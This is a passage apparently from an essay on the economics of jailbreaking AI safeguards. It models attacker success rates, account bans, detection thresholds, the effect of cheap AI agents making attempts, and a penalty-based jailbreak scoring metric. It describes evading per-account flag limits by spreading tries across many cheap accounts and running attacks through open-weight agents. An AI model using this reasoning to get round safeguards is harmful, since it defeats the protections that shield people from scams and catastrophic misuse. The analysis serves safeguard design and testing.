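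Cheap accounts make that difficult. Someone who spreads 100 tries evenly over 25 accounts gets at most four flags on each and never reaches a limit of five. The network of 20,000 accounts that Anthropic found could make 20,000 tries before any account had a second flag. Detection then removes accounts instead of people. The attacker in the detection table would lose a few accounts but return after each ban, so his chance of eventual success would go back to 100%.

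More attempts are also hard to accept when one success would be catastrophic. Detecting the successful attacker afterward would not undo the damage. In the detection table, cutting the success rate per try from 10% to 0.1% reduces each attacker's chance of success from 92% to 9%. For scams, that would prevent nine tenths of the harm. But if ten such attackers each wanted to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success would still be 61%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about 0.001% per try, a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

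For attacks like these, the defender can't rely on learning from failed attempts. It needs an attack success rate below the deterrence threshold, a way to identify would-be attackers before their first attempt, or another obstacle between the model's answer and the harm.

### When AI agents make the attempts

Most attacks have a minimum cost because they take human effort. In the trial of Anthropic's later classifiers, testers made about two tries a minute, so at $50 an hour each try cost about 43 cents. At that cost, an attacker with a $1,000 prize should give up once fewer than 0.043% of tries succeed. If an AI agent can make a try for one cent, he should continue until the rate falls below 0.001%, so the safeguard has to push the success rate 43 times lower to deter him.

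Cheaper tries matter most when an attack was barely worth starting at the old price. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and 0.1% of tries succeed. At $1 a try, the expected gain only covers the cost. At one cent a try, an attacker who can't see his results should make about 4,600 tries, which would cost him $46 and give him a 99% chance of getting in. A safeguard that had almost eliminated attempts would then face thousands from each attacker, although nobody had found a flaw in it.

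Agents also make delays less effective, because an agent can work all night and run many conversations at once. They can make better use of refusals than an impatient person would. Rewards too small to justify an hour of a person's work become worth pursuing, so there may be more attackers, each making more attempts. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, no company can ban it from planning the attack, although the company under attack can still ban the accounts it uses.

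The price of an account doesn't fall just because attempts get cheaper. If a company bans an account after five flagged attempts and a new one costs $13, each of those attempts costs at least $2.60, however cheap the agent is to run. Bans and identity checks should therefore hold up better than safeguards that depend on wearing people out. This advantage would disappear if agents learned to open convincing accounts by themselves.

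Safeguard tests need to account for this change. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual success rate counts a jailbreak that works at once the same as one that uses up the tester's whole budget. It proposes giving less credit to slower attacks. A success after K extra steps, out of a maximum of N, scores

1 − c(K/N)²

or zero if this is negative, where c here is a penalty that the researchers choose. If c is 1, a success after half of the allowed steps scores 0.75, and one that takes all of them scores zero.

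This measure would show that a safeguard had slowed attacks, but a success that scores zero still gives a real attacker everything he wanted if his agent's steps cost almost nothing. A test report would be more useful if it also gave the number of flagged requests per success, which determines how many accounts the attacker loses.

Defenders can use the same agents to look for flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's base case, the attacker has a 50% chance of compromising the system. If AI makes his search ten times as productive at the same cost, his chance rises to 84%. If it also makes the defender's discovery ten times as fast, his chance returns to 50%. To deter him from attacking at all, the defender's discovery speed multiplied by its repair speed must be ten times the level that deterred him before. In theory, faster discovery could supply all of that increase, but only if the defender can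 also turn ten times as many findings into working fixes.
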